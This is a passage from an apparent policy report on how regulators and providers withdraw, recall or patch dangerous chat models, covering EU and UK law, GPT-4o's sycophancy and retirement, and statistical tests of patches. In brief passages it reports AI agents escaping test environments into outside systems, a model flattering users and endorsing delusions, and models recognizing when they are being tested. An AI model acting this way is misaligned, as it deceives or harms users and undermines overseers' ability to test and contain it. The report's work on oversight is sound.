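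If an authority orders a correction on March 1, 2027, and the provider ignores it, a national ban could follow around March 22. If other countries wait for the objection period to end, their users could keep talking to the same version until late June. By comparison, OpenAI needed about a day to roll back its sycophantic update worldwide. The procedure therefore works mainly by pressuring the provider to act before bans take effect.

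The authority must also find that the system breaks the Act. An exception for systems that comply but are still dangerous covers only high-risk systems. According to a recital reproduced in Springlex (2024), the procedure covers dangerous high-risk systems, banned systems, and dangerous systems that violate the transparency rules. A companion app that isn't high-risk can fall into one of the last two groups, but not just by being dangerous.

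### Who supervises the best-known chat models

The original Act let the Commission's AI Office supervise a system built on a general-purpose model from the same provider. The digital omnibus generally makes the AI Office solely responsible for such systems, which include OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. It also covers systems whose model comes from another company in the same corporate group. If a small company builds a companion app on another company's API, its national authority normally remains responsible. National authorities also remain responsible for AI related to regulated products, including toys and medical devices.

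The AI Office has the same powers as a national authority, including ordering withdrawals and recalls. Before finding a violation, it must send the company its preliminary findings and explain what it is considering. The company can offer commitments, which the AI Office can make binding instead of continuing the case. If the AI Office issues an order, the company gets a "reasonable period" to comply.

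Giving the AI Office sole responsibility could delay action in an emergency. A national authority that suspects a violation can ask the AI Office to step in, but the AI Office has up to four months just to decide whether to do so. It can act sooner, however, and a single decision by the AI Office could cover the whole Union.

The AI Office can also charge a company for each day it ignores an order, up to 5 percent of its average daily income or turnover. For a provider with €10 billion in annual turnover, the charge could reach about €1.4 million a day, on top of a fine of up to €300 million.

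### The Commission's power over general-purpose models

The third route applies to the general-purpose model underneath a chat service, meaning a model that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a provider meet its basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation, or reduce a serious systemic risk. It may also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses any of these requests. Before a request is made, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider commits to reducing a systemic risk during that dialogue, its commitments can become binding.

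Using this power to withdraw a model would also affect the apps that other companies have built on it. The power is poorly suited to a companion chatbot that flatters its users, though, because a systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and have a significant impact on the Union market. The Commission could argue that a model used by hundreds of millions of people threatens public health if it reinforces delusions. The provider would answer that much weaker models also flatter their users. Models released before August 2, 2025, including GPT-4o, have until August 2027 to comply with the rules for general-purpose models.

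The Commission has been able to enforce those rules since August 2, 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, it sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had broken out of test environments and into other organizations' systems. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the replies.

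None of the three routes appears to have led to a recall of a chat model. The OpenAI and Anthropic inquiries may not test the power to order a recall, because they concern security during testing. The Act exempts research, so the companies can dispute whether it covers the incidents.

### Whether a companion chatbot is high-risk

The Act classifies a system as high-risk in two cases. In the first, the system is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. In the second, the system has a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, grading students or assessing creditworthiness. Annex III doesn't list companionship or general conversation.

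Some companions could still qualify as high-risk because of a particular feature or purpose. An app that infers sadness from a user's voice may be an emotion recognition system, which Annex III covers, but an app that infers it from typed words is not, because the Act's definition requires biometric data. A therapy app may be high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the Commission's guidelines on classification were still in draft when the omnibus appeared in July.

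For other companions, the main obligations are to disclose that the user is talking to an AI and to avoid the practices banned in Article 5. One ban covers AI that exploits a person's age, disability or social or economic situation in a way that distorts their behavior and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban covers harmful effects as well as aims, so an authority wouldn't have to prove that the company intended harm. It would still have to show that the app exploited the vulnerability, which is difficult if flattery was an accidental result of training.

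In the invented companion case, the April 10 version endorsed a delusional belief once in 20 attempts. If the provider had disclosed that the companion was an AI, an authority might find no violation on which to base an order, even if it had the results of the reruns.

A ban that took effect on December 2, 2026, shows how legislators could close this gap. It covers AI that produces realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A system with another purpose still violates the ban if its design makes such output foreseeable and reproducible and it lacks reasonable safeguards. This is close to a design defect test, and legislators could write a similar one for AI companions that encourage suicide.

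### The General Product Safety Regulation

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 13, 2024, could fill the gap because it covers consumer products whether or not they are high-risk. An authority can order a dangerous product withdrawn or recalled without finding that it breaks the AI Act. When assessing safety, the authority considers the product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" where relevant. A talking toy is clearly a product, so an authority could examine what its chat model says to children.

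It is less clear whether the regulation covers a companion app that comes without a device. It defines a product as "any item" that consumers are likely to use, without requiring the item to be tangible. It also requires authorities to consider "non-embedded items" that change how a product works, which seems to include separate software. Recital 166 of the AI Act describes the regulation as a "safety net" for AI that isn't high-risk.

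But that recital refers to AI systems "related to products," which may mean only AI connected to something physical. The EU's newer Product Liability Directive, which concerns compensation, expressly lists software as a product, while the safety regulation doesn't. The regulation's definition of recall also depends on consumers having something to return. Its broad wording and protective purpose favor including software, but an authority that used it against a large provider should expect a court challenge.

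### Italy's orders against Replika and ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has acted faster by relying on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The GDPR lets an authority order a limit or ban on processing personal data. A chat service can't answer users without processing their messages, so such an order can work like a withdrawal.

The Garante first used this power against a chat model on February 2, 2023, when it ordered Luka, the American company behind the companion app Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. The app asked new users for a name, email address and gender but didn't check their age, and the Garante found that Replika could give children unsuitable replies. Luka also couldn't rely on a contract to justify using children's data, because Italian law doesn't let children make that kind of contract.

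The order stayed in effect for more than four months, until the Garante suspended it on June 22. The conditions for the suspension included a clearer privacy notice, an age gate at registration and a waiting period to stop rejected children from immediately entering a different birth date. In April 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million and found that the age checks still had flaws. A service can therefore meet the conditions for returning without fully solving the problem.

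The Garante issued its order against ChatGPT on March 30, 2023. It objected that OpenAI hadn't properly informed people about its use of their data, had no apparent legal basis for training on it, and didn't check users' ages. It also noted that the model could give false information about people. OpenAI blocked access from Italy, and in April the Garante listed what the company had to change.

Service resumed on April 28, after about four weeks. OpenAI had published more information about its training data, given Europeans a form to object to the use of their data in training, and let people ask it to delete false information about them. Italian users also had to confirm that they were adults, or were at least 13 and had a parent's consent. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, and the company contested the fine in court.

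These orders did not require proof of injury or a finding that the model was defective. But the Garante's legal grounds shaped the remedies, which were mostly notices, age checks and control over data. None of the main conditions required a model to stop endorsing an adult's delusions. A data protection authority would have much less reason to intervene against a companion with good privacy practices and only adult users.

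Italy would also find it harder to act alone against OpenAI today. Since February 2024, its Irish subsidiary has been responsible for European users' data, so Ireland's data protection authority normally takes the lead under the GDPR. Another country's authority can still take urgent measures, but for no more than three months. Luka had no European office in 2023, so each national authority was free to act against it.

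In January 2025 the Garante issued a similar order against the Chinese companies behind DeepSeek, a chat service, after they said that European law didn't apply to them. DeepSeek also publishes open weights, and an order about the companies' own data processing doesn't disable copies that other people have downloaded.

### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom left the European Union before the Union adopted the AI Act. Its Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers write new product safety rules but creates few rules itself. The 2025 Act defines a product as a tangible item, although ministers can also regulate software that forms part of one. They could therefore set requirements for a talking toy's chat model, but probably not for a companion chatbot that people use through a website.

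Regulations from 2005 let British authorities order the recall of dangerous consumer products, generally as a last resort when voluntary action isn't enough. The regulations don't mention software. Northern Ireland follows the EU's General Product Safety Regulation under its post-Brexit arrangements, so the same app could fall under different safety rules in Belfast and London.

As in Italy, privacy law has offered a more direct route. In October 2023 the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, provisionally found that Snap hadn't properly assessed the privacy risks of My AI, the chatbot in its Snapchat app. It warned that a final notice could require Snap to stop offering My AI to British users until Snap had properly assessed those risks. Snap carried out a more thorough assessment, and the regulator closed the case in May 2024 without ordering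 a shutdown.

The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, is reviewing whether the Consumer Protection Act 1987 suits digital products and AI. The Act makes producers strictly liable for defective products but defines a product as goods or electricity, which leaves the status of software unclear. The review concerns compensation, so a reform could help an injured user sue a chat model's provider without giving any regulator the power to recall the model.

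## Withdrawing, replacing or patching a model

A company or authority that has decided to act on a dangerous chat model usually has options other than switching it off for everyone. The table lists the main actions from narrowest to widest, with rough time estimates for a hosted model.

| Action | How fast it works | Whom it reaches | What it leaves in place | Whom it may harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
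| Block an account | Minutes | One user, or one business customer and everyone who uses its app | The model for everyone else; the blocked user may open a new account | People the provider flags by mistake; customers of a blocked business |
| Change the system prompt | Hours | Everyone on the provider's own service | The tendency in the weights; apps with their own prompts | Users who now get colder or less useful replies |
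| Add a safety filter | Hours, or weeks if it needs training | Everyone whose messages pass through it | Dangerous replies that the filter misses | People whose harmless conversations it interrupts |
| Remove a feature, such as memory | Hours to days | Everyone who used the feature | The rest of the model | People who relied on the feature |
| Exclude an age group or country | Days for a country, weeks for an age group | Everyone the check identifies | The same model for everyone else, including people who evade the check | Excluded people who used the model safely; adults the check takes for children |
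| Roll back | About a day | Everyone on the service | The earlier version's faults | Users who needed the newer version's improvements |
| Retrain | Weeks or months | Everyone who gets the new version | Older versions that stay available | People exposed to the fault in the meantime |
| Retire the model | Minutes, or months with notice | Everyone who used it through that service | Often the API, and any downloaded copies | Users attached to the model; businesses that built on it |
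| Delete the weights | Minutes for one copy, longer for every backup | Everyone who depends on the provider's copies | Copies that other people hold | Injured people who need the model as evidence |

A provider can combine these actions, using a quick one to reduce the danger while it prepares a slower one. A filter that covers every route to a model may protect more people than a retirement that closes only one route, so the more drastic action isn't always safer.

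Judge Kahn's order in the stalking case blocked one account, while the FTC has ordered companies to delete entire models. Once a provider has switched a model off, deleting it adds little immediate protection, though it prevents the provider from bringing the model back. Deletion also destroys evidence, and lawsuits over a model can continue after it is withdrawn. In October 2026, eight months after GPT-4o left ChatGPT, Tech Justice Law still described the coordinated San Francisco litigation as a way to address claims about that model's design. A court that orders deletion should therefore have someone keep a sealed snapshot until the related lawsuits end.

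### How OpenAI's tests missed the sycophantic update

GPT-4o illustrates these actions well because OpenAI used several of them on that model and published its reasons. The April 2025 update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI later concluded that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

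Before the release, OpenAI had run automated tests of math, coding and general conversation. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on harm by malicious users, though staff also checked answers to questions about suicide and health. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

The automated results were generally good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call."

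The user trial was poorly suited to finding this fault, because people who enjoy flattery may rate a flattering model highly. A short trial also can't show how months of agreement affect someone. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had relied too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

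OpenAI staff monitored the update for two days before they changed the system prompt. They then took a day to roll the update back so that the service stayed stable. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so users who noticed that ChatGPT had become more agreeable had no easy way to find out why.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, to let behavior problems block a release even when the evidence was imperfect, and to let volunteers try some updates early. It also said it would announce updates along with their known limitations. These changes address the fault in the review process, but they depend on managers being willing to delay a model that users like.

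### The removal and return of GPT-4o

The sycophantic version was in service for less than a week, so users had little time to grow attached to it. They had much longer to get used to GPT-4o itself, released in May 2024. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without a transition period. Users protested, and the company soon restored the model for paying subscribers. TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026) reports that Sam Altman then promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement.

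OpenAI (2026) later said that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. Altman acknowledged in August 2025 that some people's attachment to particular models seemed stronger than attachment to earlier technology.

Bringing back GPT-4o reduced safety, since it behaved worse than its successor in the tests by Kirgis and colleagues. The warmth that subscribers missed may also have helped make the model dangerous for some of them. A provider that restores an old model because users ask for it should therefore consider strengthening its filters or disabling its memory.

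OpenAI announced the final retirement of GPT-4o on January 29, 2026, and removed it from ChatGPT on February 13. The company said only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, and newer models offered a friendlier personality and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. With ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users, 0.1 percent could still be several hundred thousand people. Users who objected campaigned under the hashtag #keep4o, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models* reported that they raised concerns about accessibility.

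Fifteen days fell short of "plenty of notice." In May 2026, OpenAI gave users longer for two older models, with 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

The retirement was also only partial. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o in their custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3, and that developers could still use it through the API. ChatGPT's voice mode still ran on a similar base model. Users kept their old conversations, but newer models answered any further messages in them, so people attached to GPT-4o had a record of the relationship but no longer got replies in the same manner.

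### Reducing the distress of a withdrawal

In its posts, OpenAI acknowledges frustration but doesn't show how many people suffered serious distress or for how long. Research on companion apps gives a better idea of how users can react. In February 2023 Luka removed erotic role-play from its Replika app. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that many users felt their companion's identity had changed, and some mourned it. Luka restored the feature to existing users the next month. When another companion app, Soulmate, shut down later that year, the communication researcher Jaime Banks surveyed several dozen of its users. Some experienced the loss as a death, and some tried to recreate their companion on another service. Neither study can show how common these reactions are, because people who post about a loss or answer a survey about it may be unusually upset.

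Advance notice of a model's retirement gives people time to prepare, but it leaves a dangerous model in service. In the earlier invented example, a model without a crisis filter gives 200 dangerous replies a week, so it would give about 430 more during a 15-day notice period. If the provider adds the filter on the day it announces the retirement, the number falls to about 43. A provider should therefore patch the model before giving notice. If no patch reduces the danger enough, it should stop the model immediately and offer support afterward.

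A good notice would include the date, what will change, and how users can save their conversations. The provider could gradually reduce the time people spend with the old model and let them try its replacement while both are available. It could also direct people who rely heavily on the model to human support.

The provider should write the withdrawal notice instead of letting a companion character announce its own retirement. It should also test how the old model responds to questions about being retired. A sycophantic model might agree with a distressed user that the company is killing it, which could make the withdrawal much harder for that user.

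American law gives providers little reason to withdraw a companion model carefully, because developers generally have no duty to avoid causing purely emotional harm. The risk of a lawsuit is greater if a user physically harms himself after losing a companion, though his family would have to prove that the careless withdrawal caused the injury.

### Ending open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI withdrew its main feature from users under 18 more gradually. On October 29, 2025, the company announced that these users would lose open-ended chat by November 25. Until then, they could chat for up to two hours a day, a limit the company planned to lower in stages, according to Fortune (2025). SiliconANGLE (2025) estimated that this affected about 10 percent of 20 million users, or roughly 2 million people.

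Character.AI said it had acted after news reports and questions from regulators. Futurism noted that the announcement didn't mention the lawsuits against the company, which then included Megan Garcia's. The company said one concern was how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly." If long conversations with a companion can themselves be harmful, a better filter for sexual or violent content won't prevent that harm.

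After Character AI cut off their access to its chatbots, minors could still create images and read their old chats, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. They also kept Stories, a more structured feature. Access to old chats may have made the change easier for some teenagers, but rereading them could also prolong an attachment.

Adults kept open-ended chat, as did any teenagers the age checks missed. While the ban was being prepared, Hwb, the Welsh government's education website, warned that users entered their own date of birth and could easily fake it. Character.AI announced a new age-estimation system, which at first relied partly on the types of characters users chose. Some adults and teenagers probably like the same characters, so this method could mistake adults for teenagers and teenagers for adults. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI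 Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that child safety advocates praised the ban but that the age checks raised questions.

### Closing one route to a model

In the fall of 2025, Google removed Gemma, its family of small open-weight models for developers, from one service after a complaint from Senator Marsha Blackburn. When someone asked whether Blackburn had been accused of rape, Gemma invented an allegation against her. Blackburn wrote to Google that this was defamation, not a harmless error. She wanted Google to remove the false material, explain why its safeguards had failed, and shut the model down until the company could control it.

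On October 31 Google took Gemma out of AI Studio, a website where developers try out models. According to VentureBeat's *Developers beware*, Google said that non-developers had been asking the model factual questions there, and that it wanted to prevent confusion. Developers could still use Gemma through the API, and *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint* notes that they could also download the weights.

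Google's response made sense if the main danger was that the public would mistake a developer's tool for a source of facts. But the same weights could still produce the false allegation for anyone who accessed them another way. Google also didn't tell VentureBeat whether it had saved developers' existing Gemma projects in AI Studio, so some developers may have lost work in the withdrawal.

Blackburn wasn't satisfied and sent a second letter, quoted in the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025). She pointed out that Gemini, Google's main model, did not invent accusations when asked the same question, and concluded that Google's design choices caused the false answer. This resembles a plaintiff's argument that a safer alternative design existed, and it has a similar weakness. Some versions of Gemma are small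 enough to run on a phone and can't store as many facts as Gemini. A more realistic alternative would be to train Gemma to decline questions about whether a named person has committed a crime.

The Center for Data Innovation's *What Senator Blackburn Gets Wrong About Google's AI* (2025) argued that Senator Blackburn's demand for a complete shutdown was excessive. It reported nearly identical false answers about several Democratic senators, which is evidence against the political bias she alleged. Those answers also suggest that the fault extended beyond a single reply, so closing one website was a limited remedy.

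### Cutting off a toy maker

A model's supplier can also cut off a business customer. FoloToy, a Singapore company, sold Kumma, an AI teddy bear that ran on GPT-4o by default. OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies after the U.S. PIRG Education Fund's report of November 13, 2025, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). FoloToy's chief executive said the company had stopped selling Kumma and all its other AI toys, according to a CNN report carried by CP24, *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM* (2025).

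Stopping sales protected future buyers, while OpenAI's suspension could also affect bears that families already owned, since the toys reached the model over the internet. But cutting off GPT-4o would not have made the toy safe, because FoloToy could connect it to another company's model. In some of PIRG's tests, the bear ran on a model from the French company Mistral and still explained where to find knives, pills and matches.

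FoloToy resumed sales after what it called a full week of review and testing. Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, found that owners could choose the newer GPT-5.1 on the toy's web portal. This suggested that OpenAI had restored access, but neither company confirmed it. eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* reported instead that, according to FoloToy's website, the bear now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Parents had little information about what had changed.

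A developer that loses one account may be able to open another. Futurism described a 2026 test in which PIRG signed up for access to models from five companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked no substantive questions about its plans, while Anthropic asked how PIRG intended to use the model and whether the product was for minors. PIRG built a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, each in less than 15 minutes. For its suspensions to work, a supplier needs to know who its customers are and which of them make products for children.

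### Customers who need a fixed version

Withdrawing a model can break software that depends on it. Suppose a clinic uses a fixed version of a model to sort appointment requests. Its staff have tested their instructions with that version, and a newer model might interpret the same instructions differently or format its answers in a way the clinic's software can't read. It could be safer for most users but still send an urgent request to the wrong queue.

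OpenAI partly addresses this by letting Enterprise and Edu customers turn on selected older models for a limited period while they adapt their work, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. This gives the clinic time to test a replacement.

Keeping a model in the API after withdrawing it from a chat app can leave a dangerous model available to others. When GPT-4o left ChatGPT but stayed in the API, another company could still have built a companion app on it. In tests by Kirgis and colleagues, GPT-4o behaved worse through the API than on ChatGPT's website, though this may not hold for an app with its own system prompt and filters.

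A provider could instead extend access only for particular uses. The clinic could keep its snapshot for appointments, while a companion app would have to switch models immediately or add a crisis filter. The provider can enforce this rule on a hosted model by blocking customers that break it. An authority that orders a withdrawal should also say whether the order covers the API. Otherwise a provider could close its own app while other companies' apps continue to use the same weights.

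### What a recall can do about open weights

A developer of open weights can remove the download link, publish a warning, offer a safer version and ask sites that host copies to take them down. These steps reduce new downloads, but the developer can't switch off or change copies that people already have.

Even contacting the holders is difficult. A developer that required people to register before downloading has a list of addresses, but it won't include anyone who got the weights from a friend or another website. Some people will have fine-tuned the model or compressed it to run on a smaller computer. Those copies no longer match the hash of the original file, so a host that searches only for that hash would miss them. A license can require people to stop using a dangerous version, but the developer has to find a violator before it can enforce the license.

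An authority can still reach many users of an open-weight model by focusing on companies that run it for many customers. If a cloud service offers the model to a thousand apps, one order can cut off all of them, and the service can warn its customers directly. The order doesn't affect private copies, but many people who talk to an open-weight model never download it.

The clinic would probably install a safer replacement, but someone who chose the old version because it lacked safeguards would not. Recall works poorly for published weights, so developers have a strong reason to test them especially thoroughly before release.

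### What lawyers want courts to order

American lawyers and researchers have begun to set out in detail what courts should require of chat model providers. *Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest proposal and reviews nearly 100 earlier orders and settlements in fields including privacy, tobacco and policing. Tech Justice Law, which represents several plaintiffs suing OpenAI, helped produce the paper, so it is partly a guide to what plaintiffs may request.

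Chapman and colleagues prefer changes that protect people without requiring them to do anything. Under their approach, a court could prohibit replies that use emotional manipulation to prolong a conversation, or a humanlike manner that increases sycophancy, even if training produced the sycophancy unintentionally. Minors should get a version without humanlike features by default. A court could also limit what a model remembers within or between conversations. Users who turn off a protection should see an on-screen warning about the risk.

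The proposal also calls for parental controls and reporting tools, but would make companies prove that these tools reduce harm, since few people use optional settings. It doesn't recommend relying on consent notices, which people learn to click through, or on staff training, which has rarely changed how products work.

Other measures concern the company itself. A senior employee would be responsible for compliance, and bonuses couldn't reward behavior that contributes to the harm. The opioid settlements, which ended pay incentives for selling more of the drugs, are a precedent for restricting bonuses. An independent monitor could inspect records, interview employees and supervise audits timed to the company's product releases.

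Chapman and colleagues recommend that companies exempt a group of users from design changes for at least 12 months, so that researchers can compare them with everyone else. This could reveal slow effects, such as growing dependence, that OpenAI's short trial in April 2025 was unlikely to detect. For chat models, however, a court should exclude safety repairs from the experiment. Otherwise, if a company patched a tendency to endorse delusions, the comparison group would keep the dangerous version for at least a year.

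The proposal also cautions that nobody can easily confirm that a company has destroyed all its data and the models derived from them, and that enforcement agencies often lack the staff and expertise to check. It suggests considering whether researchers should be able to examine the data before deletion.

Judges may find some of these requests hard to turn into enforceable orders. Under Rule 65(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an injunction must describe in reasonable detail what it forbids or requires. An order not to be sycophantic would probably fail that test, and it would also invite a First Amendment challenge. An order to turn off memory for minors is much clearer. For faults that no single feature controls, a court could set a maximum failure rate and let the provider decide how to meet it. For example, the court could require that a model endorse a delusion in no more than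 one of 1,000 specified test conversations.

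## Checking whether the patch removed the defect

If a court limits a model to endorsing a delusion in at most one of 1,000 test conversations, someone has to check whether the provider has met that limit. Toaster recalls offer little guidance. Toastmaster got back only 7 percent of its toasters, but each return removed a fire hazard. The provider of a hosted model can patch it for every user within hours and still not know whether the patch worked, because the fault is a tendency. The patch may make the fault rarer without removing it, and the fault may persist in long conversations or reappear in a later version.

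### A procedure for testing a patch

In the invented companion case, the April 10 version endorsed a user's delusion about his medication once in 20 attempts, compared with once in 1,000 for the March version. The provider issued a patch on April 30. The provider or an outside tester could check it as follows:

1. Define the fault as something a reader can see in a reply, such as a statement that the user's medication is poison. "Sycophancy" is too vague, because two graders may disagree about it.
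2. Run the old and new versions on the same conversations, with the same system prompt, filter and memory that users get. Otherwise, easier conversations could make the new version look safer than it is.
3. Include conversations that the engineers didn't use to make the patch. Some should run to a hundred messages or more, and others should involve different delusions. A model that has learned not to confirm a poisoning may still agree that the neighbors are spies.
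4. Look for new harms. Testers can ask harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, for example about a drug's side effects, and count how often each version refuses.
5. Release the patch to a small share of users first, then to more.
6. Monitor real conversations for the same fault.
7. Repeat the tests after every update, including changes to the system prompt or filter.

A gradual release leaves most users with the dangerous version for longer. The provider can avoid this by rolling back for everyone or adding a filter for everyone, then releasing the permanent repair in stages.

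The first stage also has to be large enough to reveal a rare fault. In the earlier filter example, 10,000 of 10 million weekly conversations involve a crisis, and the unpatched model gives a dangerous reply in 2 percent of them. If the provider releases a patch to 1 percent of users, those users will have about 100 crisis conversations in a week. Even if the patch does nothing, there is a 13 percent chance that none of those conversations contains a dangerous reply (0.98^100). If the provider releases it to 10 percent of users instead, it should expect about 20 dangerous replies if the patch does nothing, and would almost certainly notice.

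### How much a clean test proves

If testers run *n* independent conversations and the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When testers see none, they can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any rate that would make that result less than 5 percent likely. The highest rate they can't rule out is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The table applies this rule to the 10,000 weekly crisis conversations.

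| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Dangerous replies a week at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 30 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |

The true rate may be much lower than these upper limits. But a provider with one failure in 1,000 tests would comply with the court's order even though its true rate could be as high as 4.7 in 1,000. A judge who wants confidence that the true rate is below one in 1,000 should require at least 3,000 tests and allow no failures.

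The April 10 version of the companion would have had only a 0.6 percent chance of getting through 100 attempts without endorsing the delusion, so 100 clean attempts after the patch are good evidence that it helped. Showing that the patched version is as safe as the March one would take about 3,000 clean attempts.

The formula assumes that the tests are independent. Running 30 scripted conversations 100 times each produces 3,000 results, but testers learn little from them about conversations unlike those 30. Even if the testers had picked the 30 at random from real conversations and the model never failed, nearly 10 percent of real conversations could still trigger the fault.

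If an AI grader misses one dangerous reply in five, 3,000 tests in which it flags nothing rule out only dangerous-reply rates above 1.25 in 1,000. Testers should measure the grader's miss rate by giving it replies that clinicians have already marked as dangerous.

### Why real conversations may go differently

People who write test conversations know which fault they are looking for, so they tend to state the delusion clearly. A real user may mention it as a joke, return to it a week later, or mix it with a request for help with a tax form. Real users also react to what the model writes, which neither a replayed log nor an AI model playing the user fully reproduces.

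The model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could often distinguish test conversations from real ones, though less accurately than people could. A provider can reduce this problem by basing its tests on real conversations, with users' permission and with their names removed.

Monitoring real use avoids these problems, but dangerous replies are so rare that most flagged conversations can be harmless. Suppose the patched model gives 20 dangerous replies a week among 10 million conversations. An automated monitor that catches all 20 but wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000 would also produce about 10,000 false alarms. Staff who read 500 of the flagged conversations would expect to find about one dangerous reply. A provider that reports few confirmed failures should therefore also report how many conversations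 its staff read.

### OpenAI's results from October 2025

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives three kinds of before-and-after figures.

| Measure | Psychosis, mania and delusions | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
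| Estimated fall in faulty replies in real use, compared with the August version | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies to difficult conversations, compared with GPT-4o, as graded by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Replies to difficult conversations that met OpenAI's standards, August and October versions, as graded by AI models | 27%, then 92% | 77%, then 91% | 50%, then 97% |

The results all agree, which is evidence of a real improvement, but the rows measure different things. The clinicians compared the October version with GPT-4o, so their figures don't show what the October update itself changed. A "faulty" reply here is one that fell short of OpenAI's standards in any respect, so it may not have been dangerous.

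OpenAI published only the percentage by which the failure rate in real use fell after the update, not the rate before or after it. Without a starting rate, nobody outside the company can work out how many people still got a faulty reply. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which came to more than a million people. If 1 percent of them had received a faulty reply before the update, a 65 percent reduction would still leave more than 3,500 people a week receiving one.

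Psychiatrists and psychologists graded more than 1,800 replies. They belonged to a network of clinicians working with OpenAI, some of whom also wrote example answers or advised on the company's approach, so the review was not independent. The graders agreed only 71 to 77 percent of the time. A court can't enforce a limit of one failure in 1,000 if experts disagree on about one in four replies. It would need a narrower definition of failure, such as a reply that gives instructions for self-harm.

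The difficult conversations also favored the new version. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built these tests around cases its existing models handled poorly. The tests are useful for checking whether an old fault is gone, but they leave out conversations that the old version handled well and the new one might not. OpenAI cautions that the error rates don't represent ordinary use.

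The addendum reports some side effects. The new version answered 44 percent of a set of factual questions correctly, down from 46 percent, and its rate of invented answers rose from 49 to 52 percent. Its score for avoiding extremist content fell from 93.3 to 92.5 percent, while its scores for the other kinds of prohibited content improved. These losses are small, and most people would accept them in exchange for fewer dangerous replies about suicide. But OpenAI gave no figure for how often the new version refuses harmless requests, which is the most likely side effect of making a model stricter.

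OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95 percent reliable on a deliberately difficult set of long conversations, which still allows up to one failure in 20. In May 2026, OpenAI described a further update that uses "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognize risks that become clear only over time. OpenAI also tested everyday chats and found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries. This is useful evidence that the update didn't make ordinary replies worse, although user preferences didn't reveal the sycophancy of April 2025.

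Independent evidence is more limited. Kirgis and colleagues found much less harmful behavior in ChatGPT-5 than in ChatGPT-4o, which fits the clinicians' results. But they did not compare the same model before and after October 3.

### Whether a patch lasts

A model that passes a test after being patched may still fail it later. If the patch is a line in the system prompt, an employee can delete it by mistake, or a new version of the model may follow it less reliably. If the patch is in the weights, further training can weaken it, as Qi and colleagues showed by training a model on ten harmful examples.

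Attempts to remove knowledge from trained models have often turned out to be superficial. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger took models that had been made to "forget" certain facts and retrained them on some of those facts. The models recovered 88 percent of their original accuracy on the remaining facts. The forgetting methods had apparently left the knowledge in the weights and mostly stopped the models from using it. The same year, Jakub Łucki and colleagues found that training on as few as ten unrelated examples could restore most of the knowledge hidden by one leading method.

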